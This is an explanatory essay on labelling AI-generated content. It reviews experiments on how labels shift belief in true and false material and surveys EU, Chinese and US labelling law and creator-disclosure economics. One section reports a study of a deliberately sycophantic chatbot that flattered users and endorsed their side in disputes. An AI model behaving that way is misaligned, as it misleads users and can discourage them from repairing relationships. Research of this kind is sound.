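Lawmakers, platforms and users expect labels to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person or a generated picture for a photograph. They also expect labels to help people judge whether a claim is true, and to help them keep trusting genuine photographs and recordings when convincing fakes are common.

One label can't easily do all of this, because it reports only how something was made, not whether it is true. An AI picture can illustrate a true story, and a person can put a false caption under a real photograph. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that users often miss this distinction. They ran five focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union, many of whom thought labels would help them spot misinformation. One said that with labels "you don't have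 to question yourself whether something is real or not".

Labels can tell people where something came from, if people notice them. In the sales-call experiment, the notice corrected a mistake many customers were probably making. But only about a third of the readers of a labelled nutrition text could say that an AI had written it, and nearly half of the people shown a labelled news picture said it was not AI-generated.

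Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that most social media platforms rely on uploaders to label their own content. Some platforms also read metadata that the AI tool has added to the file, but a screenshot removes it. Anyone who wants to deceive can use a tool that adds no metadata and then say nothing, so labels work best on people who aren't trying to deceive.

### True and false health posts

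The worst result for labels comes from a 2026 experiment in the Journal of Science Communication. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the reliability of eight posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written the posts in the style of the social network Weibo, using articles about food safety and disease prevention from a Chinese rumour-debunking site. Four posts gave the correct science, and four repeated the rumours. Each post was randomly shown either with no label or with a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

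Without the label, people rated the true posts 0.84 points above the false ones. The label lowered ratings of the true posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of the false ones by 0.71, so people could no longer tell the two apart. The false posts then scored 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective but cold. Seeming objective makes a false claim sound factual, and seeming cold counts against the explanations in a true post. This is not fully convincing, because the true posts also contained facts and should have gained some of the same authority.

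The result may not hold elsewhere. It rests on four false posts, and the label raised their ratings by about 1.05 points for food safety but only about 0.37 for disease prevention. The researchers had kept only false posts that people rated between 1.5 and 2.5 in an earlier test, so the ratings had more room to rise than to fall. The participants may also have liked AI more than a Western audience would, which matters because, on food safety, the label raised belief in false posts by 1.42 points among people with a fairly positive view of AI and by 0.69 among those with a more negative one.

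Other experiments have not found this pattern. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, the label lowered belief in true and false items by similar amounts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study by Li and Yang in which labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought true or false articles were. The Chinese result shows that a label can backfire badly, but it is probably not typical.

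### True and false claims beside pictures

For their main study, in April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts that looked like news on social media, and asked whether they believed each post's claim. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had real photographs. In each half, six posts made a true claim and six made a false one, so the type of image did not indicate whether the claim was true. One of the false posts, for example, presented a real photograph as evidence of an unknown species in Chernobyl.

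One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a final group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the real photographs had a false one.

The label did help with AI-generated misinformation. People correctly rejected a false claim beside an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. For the other combinations, the researchers' statistical model implies roughly these changes for a typical person and post:

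| Picture | Claim | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | +3 points |
| AI-generated | True | −5 points |
| Real photograph | False | −3 points |
| Real photograph | True | +1 point (could be chance) |

People seem to have taken a label to mean that the claim was false and a missing label to mean that it was true. When a third of the AI images were missing their labels, people were more likely to believe both true and false claims shown beside AI images.

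The researchers also calculated a measure of how well each person told true claims from false ones, where 0 means not at all. It averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general leaning towards belief or doubt, the share of correct answers would be

Φ(0.47/2) ≈ 59% without labels

Φ(0.41/2) ≈ 58% with labels

This one-point loss was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges, but better evidence that labels don't improve their judgment much.

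Höltervennhoff, quoted in Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), says that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey suggests that labels didn't make people more cautious overall. People who saw labels were no more inclined to call claims false than people who didn't. They became more suspicious of claims beside labelled pictures and less suspicious of the rest.

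The experiment probably overstates how often labels hurt true stories today. A quarter of the posts paired a true claim with a realistic AI image, which news organisations still rarely do. The researchers had to create these posts by rewriting the captions of false ones. But this harm will matter more if such images become common in honest reporting.

Of the participants who saw labels, 75.7% still wanted them on real platforms. But 67% of those whose labels were all correct thought some AI images had gone unlabelled, so people can want labels without fully trusting them.

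### Implied authenticity

Implied authenticity may explain why belief in real photographs with false captions rose. If a platform labels AI pictures, an unlabelled picture can seem to have passed a check. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found the same pattern with fact-checking warnings on headlines and called it the implied truth effect. Another possible explanation, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that labels draw attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks such as false captions.

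*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested the idea on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online. Some people saw no labels, while others saw three of the AI pictures labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated whether the events had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

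Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations). Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much. In Pennycook's study, the rise was about a third as large as the drop.

These ratios compare one labelled picture with one unlabelled picture, but a feed usually has many more unlabelled ones. In this experiment, the three labelled pictures lost about 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 in total, and the nine unlabelled ones gained about 9 × 0.019 = 0.17, so the side effect across the whole feed was more than half as large as the intended effect.

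Not all of that side effect was bad. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, as it should if labels are meant to protect trust in real records. Belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to show that the two gains differ.

Implied authenticity therefore helps when an unlabelled picture is honest, but it also gives undeserved credibility to real photographs with false captions and to fakes whose makers removed the metadata. Because labelling will always miss some fakes, Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that even a small gain in the credibility of those fakes could add up across a large platform.

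The effect may be specific to pictures. Altay and Gilardi found no sign of it in headlines, although they could easily have missed an effect of 0.057 standard deviations.

General warnings damage trust in real records more than labels on particular items do. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos of people) made viewers more sceptical of every video, including real ones. Pennycook's team reduced the implied truth effect, in which people assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check, by marking checked headlines as verified.

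### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Labels might also protect people by weakening a harmful influence, whether or not they help people judge facts. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments had found that a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to repair a quarrel.

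The researchers recruited 2,800 people and analysed the answers of 2,610, all of whom had been in a dispute with someone, such as over excluding a person or making them uncomfortable. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except for a group that saw none. The table shows the differences from that group in standard deviations:

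| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI, not human | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

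Any of the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but people felt just as understood and cared for.

The paper's title is a little firmer than its results. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The strongest warning probably did not increase people's willingness to repair the dispute by that much, since the 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.09. Both stronger warnings may still have usefully reduced people's belief that they were right, since those intervals extend to about −0.20. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's influence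 any warning removed.

Still, the result agrees with the earlier persuasion experiment, in which an AI label did not measurably weaken policy messages. It also suggests that a warning could make people less careful by leading them to think they have allowed for the flattery when they haven't. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how the chatbot behaves, for example by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side.

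Labels that warn of harm may do more than AI-origin labels to stop people spreading false content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels about AI origin alone hardly changed whether people intended to engage with misleading posts. Labels warning that a post could mislead, with or without information about AI origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. In the German experiment, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels worked equally well, but it measured belief instead of sharing, so the findings don't conflict.

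### Good advice refused and sound information doubted

Despite these modest benefits, labels can make people doubt true information. The label on the British basic-income article reduced its perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale, and the share of correct answers was about three percentage points lower among people who had read labelled CDC messages. These effects are small for each reader, but they apply to every accurate item that carries a label, whereas labels help only when the item is false.

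Refusing good advice could do much more harm. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, which puts the physicians at about 20%.

Suppose that a label led one patient in ten to reject the system's diagnosis and rely on a physician like those instead. Among 100 patients with cases of this kind, the number of correct diagnoses lost would be about

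100 × 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.20) = 6.5

No drug or test would get approval lightly if it caused six or seven missed diagnoses per hundred patients.

Published case records differ from real patients, who forget symptoms, describe them badly and don't always turn up for tests. A correct diagnosis also helps only if treatment follows. The cases in a medical journal are very different from the problems most people take to a doctor, and someone who rejects the AI's advice may see a specialist instead.

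The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero. In the medical-advice experiment by Reis and colleagues, labels lowered people's stated willingness to follow advice but did not reliably change how many saved a link to the service. Labels could also help correct some misdiagnoses. Even at its best, the system was wrong on 15% of the cases, and a patient who knows that an AI made the diagnosis may be more likely to ask for a second opinion.

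### When the benefits outweigh the costs

Invented numbers show how the two sides compare. Suppose that people come across 1,000 labelled items, of which 900 are sound and 100 are false. Believing a sound item is worth 1 to the reader, and believing a false one costs 5. The label makes people 10 percentage points less likely to believe any item, so

harm avoided = 100 × 0.10 × 5 = 50

benefit lost = 900 × 0.10 × 1 = 90

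The label causes a net loss of 40 units. If 300 of the 1,000 items are false, the same label prevents 300 × 0.10 × 5 = 150 units of harm and loses 700 × 0.10 × 1 = 70 units of benefit, for a net gain of 80.

The pattern from the Chinese health posts gives a very different result. The scale there ran from 1 to 5, a span of 4 points. If moving across the whole scale means going from no belief to full belief, the label lowered belief in true posts by about 5 percentage points and raised belief in false ones by about 18. With 100 false items in 1,000, the change would be

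−(900 × 0.05 × 1) − (100 × 0.18 × 5) = −45 − 90 = −135

With 300 false items, the result would be −35 − 270 = −305. A label that raises belief in falsehoods does more harm when there are more of them.

The general rule is

net gain per item = p × c × F − (1 − p) × b × S

where p is the share of labelled items that are false, c is the cost of believing a false item and b is the benefit of believing a sound one. F and S are the drops in belief that the label causes in false and sound items, and either is negative if belief rises. The label is worth having when the result is above zero.

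If the label lowers belief in both kinds of item equally, as Altay and Gilardi found for headlines, F and S cancel out of the comparison. The label then pays only if

p > b/(b + c)

If believing a false item does five times as much harm as believing a true one does good (b = 1, c = 5), more than a sixth of the labelled items must be false for labels to be worthwhile. If only 10% are false, the harm must be more than nine times the good. The results for AI images from Höltervennhoff and colleagues raise this threshold. The drop was 3 points for false claims and 5 for true ones, so with the same b and c, at least a quarter of the claims must be false.

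If few readers notice the label, F and S both shrink in proportion, so the gain or loss gets smaller but doesn't change sign. Making a label more prominent therefore increases whichever gain or loss the rule already produces.

The same rule applies to implied authenticity, with the signs reversed. If belief in all unlabelled items rises equally, people benefit as long as fewer than b/(b + c) of those items are false. So labels work best when most labelled items are false and most unlabelled ones are true. The German experiment came close, since every labelled picture was a fake and six of the nine unlabelled ones were real. Labelled health advice that a doctor has checked is close to the opposite case. As people use AI for more honest work, p will fall, and a label that was a net benefit may become a net harm.

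The formula includes only the effects of belief, so it leaves out moral arguments for telling people what they are dealing with. It also treats b and c as fixed, though they vary widely between kinds of content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market. Belief in that picture was harmful, but doubting a similar real one for a few minutes, until reporters confirmed it, would have done little harm. A few minutes of doubt about an accurate diagnosis would also do little harm, but a patient who never acts on the diagnosis could lose far more than a reader who skips a true headline.

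## What do labelling laws require?

The European Union's AI Act requires visible notices on chatbots, on AI pictures, video and audio realistic enough to pass as authentic, and on AI-written text about public matters that no responsible person has checked. Most AI-written fiction and advertising copy therefore needs no visible label there. China's rules are broader, while California and New York have mostly legislated for particular uses, such as companion chatbots. None of these laws bases the duty to label on whether the content is false, although that largely determines whether a label helps readers.

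### Who has to act under Article 50

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. They fall on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets the article. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

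Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity has no duty under the Act to label it, and neither does a platform that only hosts the post. The company behind the AI tool must still put a hidden mark in the file, and the Commission encourages platforms to preserve such marks. People will still see unlabelled fakes that comply with the Act's labelling rules, and implied authenticity could make these a little more believable.

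Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when an AI system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical characteristics. The label experiments have little bearing on that duty, which concerns surveillance more than content.

### Chatbots

Providers must design any AI system that talks directly to people so that users learn it is AI by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission doesn't accept a notice buried in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant". An AI voice on the telephone has to say that it is AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be needed where people could be misled or become attached, as with health advice and AI companions.

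No notice is necessary when the AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but the fact that most people know chatbots exist isn't enough to exempt a public chatbot.

This duty covers one of the most damaging labels in the experiments, the notice that cut purchases by almost 80% in the sales-call study by Luo and colleagues. Disclosing later in the call did less damage, but companies in the EU can't delay the notice. Chatbots that comfort people must also identify themselves as AI, so their users won't get the extra comfort that people felt when they wrongly believed a person had replied.

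Customer-service staff who use AI to help write replies don't need to give this notice if they properly review what they send. By the same reasoning, a doctor could check and edit a ChatGPT draft and send it to a patient without the notice, but the notice would be compulsory if a chatbot sent the same words directly. Reis and colleagues tested replies that ChatGPT drafted and a doctor edited, and people rated them lower when the label mentioned both the doctor and the AI.

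### Hidden marks

Providers must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary compliance guide drafted by independent experts, describes how. Under the code, most files need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself, as a backup because metadata is easy to lose. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss) needs no mark.

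Providers must make a detector available as well, in principle free of charge.

The European Commission exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar or translating a text, from the labelling duty. It also exempts computer code. The duty does apply to software that summarises or substantially rewrites a text.

AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The guidelines limit this grace period to marking and detection, so it did not cover chatbot notices or visible labels. The Commission's web page for the code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, mentions the grace period straight after the marking and labelling duties, which could suggest that the period covers both. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another, according to Paul, Weiss.

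### Deepfakes, art and advertising

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. Deployers must label deepfakes visibly, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Content must meet both parts of the definition. The European Commission counts something as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic person qualifies, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. But realism alone isn't enough. A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie needs no label, because audiences don't expect film backgrounds to be authentic, but a film that makes a real actor look younger does need one.

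A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, which need a notice that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission allows this notice on an exhibition leaflet, on an entrance ticket or in the credits. The code lists end credits as an example, but they seem to come too late, because the code also requires the notice by the time people first see the deepfake.

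The ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. This matters for documentaries, where a discreet credit might not stop viewers from mistaking a reconstruction for real footage.

In its final guidelines, the Commission accepts that some advertisements may be evidently creative or fictional, so the lighter rule may apply to them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the lighter rule doesn't extend to advertising, but it cites a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines, which were stricter. A video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product to persuade viewers to buy it needs the full label. So does a picture that makes the product look better than it is. A picture of a real car against an AI-generated background needs no label if it doesn't mislead people about the car.

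### Text that somebody has checked

AI-written text needs a visible label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and science. Fantasy novels are not covered, and neither are ordinary product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

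Even text on these subjects needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

ChatGPT wrote the nutrition texts in the study by König and colleagues, but a nutrition scientist checked them, so a publisher that took responsibility for them could print them without a label. The British news article about basic income would need a label if no editor had reviewed it. In that experiment the notice came at the end, but the code calls for it at the top or near the headline.

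Because of this exemption, if publishers label only when they must, an "AI" label on a news article means that nobody has taken responsibility for checking it. That is a better reason for doubt than AI origin alone. But readers are unlikely to know the rule, and publishers can label checked articles voluntarily. The European Commission also states in the code that labels are not meant to show how trustworthy the content is.

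The exemption gives publishers a reason to check AI text, since they can then avoid the label penalty. But it doesn't protect them if someone else reveals that they used AI. A health agency could lawfully publish reviewed AI text without mentioning AI and still lose trust if a newspaper reported the AI use, as the CDC did in the experiment by Long and colleagues.

Across the uses that researchers have tested, Article 50 works out roughly as follows:

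| Use | Visible notice required in the EU |
|---|---|
| Health advice or comfort from a chatbot | Yes, at the start, and probably reminders |
| Sales call by an AI voice | Yes, aloud at the start |
| AI-written news or health article | Yes, unless someone has reviewed the substance and taken responsibility |
| AI-written story or poem | No |
| Realistic AI picture with a news story | Yes if it could pass as authentic, even after editorial review |
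| Artwork containing a deepfake | Yes, but a discreet one if the work is evidently artistic |
| Advertising copy | No, unless it makes claims about matters such as health |
| Advertisement with lifelike AI customers | Yes |
| Letter to an employee, or a consultant's advice to a client | No |

Article 50 therefore doesn't require most of the disclosures that lowered trust in the people who made them in the workplace experiments, such as a manager's admission that ChatGPT drafted a dismissal letter. A workplace's own policy might still require them.

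### The icons and the fines

Under the code, a visible label must show the letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click. On a picture, the top right corner is one suitable place. A video should show the label at the beginning, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. These labels are probably harder to miss than the one in the nutrition study, so their effects, good or bad, could be larger.

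The European Commission offers three free icons: a plain "AI", one that adds "generated" and one that adds "modified". It tested designs on people in several EU countries for noticeability, understanding, trust and how authentic the content seemed. All the designs were easy to notice, and those with an added word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Commission gives no sample sizes or effect sizes in the code, though it promised to publish the study. It also doesn't report whether the icons made people doubt accurate content, which matters more than noticeability for judging how much harm labelling does.

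The added word is optional. According to PPC Land, one possible reason is copyright, because "generated" could imply that a work has no human author and therefore no copyright protection. That gives publishers a motive to use "modified" when it is accurate. The word may not prevent lower ratings, since readers in the experiments by Raj and colleagues marked down AI-assisted stories as much as AI-written ones.

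About 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that haven't signed must show that their own methods are adequate.

The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes

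€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a studio with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### The dispute over too many labels

The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) appeared on 8 May. In June, European audiovisual associations wrote to the Commission that it would force broadcasters to label large amounts of harmless material. They argued that the clutter would make professional media look unreliable and teach viewers to ignore labels. They had three main objections:

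- The draft stretched "existing" people and places to cover anything realistic.
- It judged deception by the most easily misled viewer instead of an average one.
- It turned a deadline for giving notice into a duty to keep repeating it.

The Commission kept much of this in the final guidelines and gave its reasons. An invented but plausible person or event can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one. Content can count as a deepfake if it would fool children or people who know little about AI, since they may be in the audience. People who join a broadcast partway through may miss a notice that appeared only at the beginning.

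The final text limits the duty in ways that address some of the complaints. Deployers don't have to label small changes, such as removing a passer-by from the background, and can take into account what audiences expect from a format. They need to consider only the audience they could reasonably foresee. The European Commission also asks for repeated notices only where possible and appropriate.

The evidence partly supports the associations. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI pictures made people doubt some true claims, but in one by Altay and Gilardi, labels on headlines didn't change trust in news or journalists. Most label experiments last only minutes, so they can't show whether people stop noticing labels after months of seeing them.

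The associations have a stronger argument about professional review. A newspaper can avoid labelling AI text by checking it, but a broadcaster that has checked an AI reconstruction just as carefully must still label it if it counts as a deepfake. The difference has some justification, because a viewer may mistake a lifelike picture for a record of the event itself, even if the script is accurate. But labelling more checked material also lowers the share of labelled items that are false, which makes labels less useful.

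### China, California and New York

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and, unlike the EU rules, cover ordinary users and platforms. AI services must put hidden marks in the metadata of the files they generate. They must also add visible labels where the service could confuse the public, including for human-like chat and writing, synthetic voices, altered faces and realistic scenes. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for marks and, depending on the evidence, label a post as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated.

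The Chinese rules do not generally exempt text that an editor has checked, so AI fiction and reviewed health advice can need visible labels that they wouldn't need in Europe. A user can ask the service for an unlabelled copy but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The platform labels resemble the red notice that backfired in the Chinese experiment on health posts, which is a reason to test the official wording.

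The American rules below are as legislators had enacted them by the end of 2025:

| Law | Start date | What triggers the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended by AB 853) | 2 August 2026 | AI origin of images, video or audio from a provider with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden mark, free detector and the option of a visible label |
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | AI-generated clinical message to a patient that no licensed professional has reviewed | Disclaimer and a way to reach a person |
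| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbot that a reasonable person could take for a human | Notice that it is AI |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Use of an AI companion | Notice at the start and every three hours in long sessions |
| New York synthetic performer law | June 2026 | Lifelike AI performer in an advertisement | Conspicuous disclosure |

California's general law doesn't cover text, including written advice, news and fiction. It lets users decide whether a picture carries a visible label. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires large platforms to show users the origin data in files. California's compromise on patient messages is much like the EU's on public-interest text, in that a professional's review removes the need for a label.

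New York's advertising law requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated people, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone about the product. The law exempts audio advertisements and some promotions for films, television programmes and video games. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, so the lost clicks could matter more to a large advertiser than the fine.

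## Do labels change what developers and creators do?

Disclosure rules can reduce what creators earn from AI work. The best evidence for this comes from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. There is less evidence on how creators respond. On the games store Steam, which requires developers to disclose AI use, the share of new games that disclose it has grown quickly, so the rule hasn't stopped developers from using AI. The idea that labels make companies less willing to improve their AI is still a prediction from economic theory.

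### When disclosing pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube on which each creator makes one item, with or without AI. An item made without AI has a quality of 1. An item made with AI costs less to make and has a quality of v, which may be above or below 1. If the item carries an AI label, viewers value it at f × v, where f is between 0 and 1 and differs between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others.

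A creator who hides AI use runs a risk. The platform detects it with probability b, and viewers then multiply the item's value by a further factor k, also below 1, because the creator misled them. The platform can add a fine, p. If the platform keeps a share r of the revenue, an item costs c to make without AI, and AI cuts that cost to a fraction δ of c, the creator's expected profit is

No AI: (1 − r) − c

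AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc

AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [b × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − b) × v] − δc

Without fines, the last two lines simplify a great deal. Both contain the same production cost, the same platform share and the same v, so disclosing pays at least as well as hiding if f ≥ b × f × k + (1 − b), which rearranges to

f ≥ (1 − b)/(1 − b × k)

Suppose exposure halves the item's remaining value, so k = 0.5. If the platform catches 80% of hidden AI use, the threshold is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and a creator should disclose unless the label would remove more than two-thirds of the item's value. If the platform catches only half, the threshold is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and a creator is better off hiding AI use if the label would remove more than a third.

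Creators whose audiences most dislike AI therefore have the most to gain from hiding it, so labels will tend to be missing where viewers would most want them. In the full model, creators with the least tolerant audiences avoid AI unless it is very good, those with moderately tolerant audiences may use it secretly, and those with tolerant audiences disclose it.

A large enough fine makes everyone disclose. The fine, in the same units as v, must be at least v × (1 − b)/b. That is a quarter of the item's full value if b = 0.8 and all of it if b = 0.5. A fixed fine deters less as AI improves, because not disclosing a better item earns more.

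The same formula shows how good detection must be for a label of a given cost. Solving for b gives

b ≥ (1 − f)/(1 − f × k)

With k = 0.5 again, the drops measured in earlier experiments would need these detection rates:

| Measured drop | f | Detection rate at which disclosing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of creative writing, 6.2% | 0.94 | 12% |
| Likes on TikTok, about 7.5% | 0.925 | 14% |
| Purchases after a chatbot's sales call, 79.7% | 0.20 | 89% |

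The model treats a fall in ratings or likes as an equal fall in income, which may be wrong. The value of k is also a guess. If exposure reduced income by only another 10% (k = 0.9), disclosing would earn the TikTok creator more than hiding once the detection rate passed about 45%. The health-message experiment found that exposure damaged trust in the agency more than a label did, but it did not measure lost income. The model therefore isn't enough to tell whether most creators would earn more by hiding AI use, though it shows that the answer depends more on detection and exposure than on the label's wording.

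### What a disclosure rule does to a platform and its creators

Wu and colleagues compare two policies. Under the first, the platform labels the AI content it detects. Under the second, creators must also disclose their AI use. The platform earns more under the disclosure rule only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. Creators as a group always earn less under the rule. It always reduces the amount of unlabelled AI content, but it can lower the average quality of what people see once AI work is better than human work.

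A numerical example using their equations shows how this happens. Suppose that AI work is 10% better than human work (v = 1.1), and that an item costs 0.5 to make without AI and 0.4 with it. The platform keeps 30% of revenue and detects 60% of AI use, k is 0.8, and creators' values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Outcome | Detection only | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 37% | 22% |
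| Share of all content that is unlabelled AI work | 15% | 0% |
| Average quality | 1.037 | 1.022 |
| Creators' total profit | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Platform's revenue | 0.2976 | 0.2986 |

The rule cuts creators' profit by about 5% and raises the platform's revenue by about 0.3%. The platform gains because the creators who give up AI have audiences that would have heavily discounted the labelled work. With these numbers, the rule helps the platform only when v is between about 0.86 and 1.14. Below that range nobody uses AI, and above it the platform earns more from detection alone.

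Average quality here is what blind raters would measure, so the drop overstates viewers' loss if they care about human origin for its own sake.

The model assumes that viewers give unlabelled work full value, even though some must suspect hidden AI use, and that creators wrongly accused of using AI can always clear their names for free. In practice, suspicion and false accusations can both hurt people who use no AI, which would strengthen the case for a disclosure rule that worked.

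### The reward for making AI better

AI quality is fixed in the model, but the same discount could affect how hard developers try to improve it. If buyers pay f × v for labelled work, a gain in quality earns only a fraction f of what it would earn without the label.

Suppose that each unit of quality is worth €1 million in sales and a developer can raise v from 1.0 to 1.2 for €150,000. The improvement brings in €200,000 without a label, €186,000 with f = 0.93 and €120,000 with f = 0.6, so it is worth making in the first two cases but not the third. With a label, a project is worthwhile only if its unlabelled sales would be at least 1/f times its cost. That multiple is 1.67 for an f of 0.6 but only 1.08 for an f of 0.93, so a label penalty of the size found for stories or TikTok posts would stop only projects that were barely worthwhile without a label.

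The effect should be even smaller for a company that sells a general-purpose model, because much of the model's use carries no visible label. If a fifth of the company's income came from labelled uses with an f of 0.93, the reward for improvement would fall by 0.2 × 0.07, or 1.4%. With the same f, the reward would fall by the full 7% for a company that sells only AI presenters for advertisements.

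This argument also depends on the penalty being proportional. If a label takes the same fixed amount off every item, better work earns as much extra as it would without a label, though the developer may still decide that the market is too small to enter. If the penalty shrinks as AI improves, a label can increase the reward for improvement. For example, if f rises from 0.8 to 0.9 as v rises from 1.0 to 1.2, revenue per item rises from 0.80 to 1.08, a gain of 0.28 compared with 0.20 without a label.

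There is some evidence that the penalty for using AI shrinks as the AI improves. In the meta-analysis of 440 effects, people's dislike of AI was strongest when it performed worse than a human and weakest when it performed better. But among Airbnb host profiles, the more trustworthy ones lost more trust when readers suspected AI. Some buyers also object to AI regardless of quality, so better AI art won't win them back. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) describes players on Steam who enjoyed a game and still voted against it because it used AI. One called a game close to "a perfect 100/100" but would not recommend it because of some AI-made set dressing.

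All of this assumes that buyers can see how good the work is. If they can't, a developer gets little reward for quality with or without a label, which is the best argument that disclosure could help good AI.

### Labels and the market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and stop selling, so the average gets worse and the price falls further. Undisclosed low-grade AI output could drive out honest producers in the same way, because buyers who have been disappointed will pay less for everything.

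Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built an experimental market of this kind, in which a good AI system was worth 27 coins per decision to a user and a lemon 4.5. Buyers who can't tell them apart should pay up to

27 × (1 − L) + 4.5 × L

where L is the share of lemons. That is 20.25 coins if three systems in ten are lemons and 13.5 if six are. If a good system costs 15 coins to supply, its developer can stay in business in the first market but not in the second.

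An AI label only partly solves this problem. It separates AI work from human work, which can protect careful human creators if most hidden AI output is poor. But it puts good and bad AI work under the same notice, so the price of labelled work reflects the average of the two. The label doesn't give developers of good systems the signal of quality they need, because it shows buyers only that the work came from AI.

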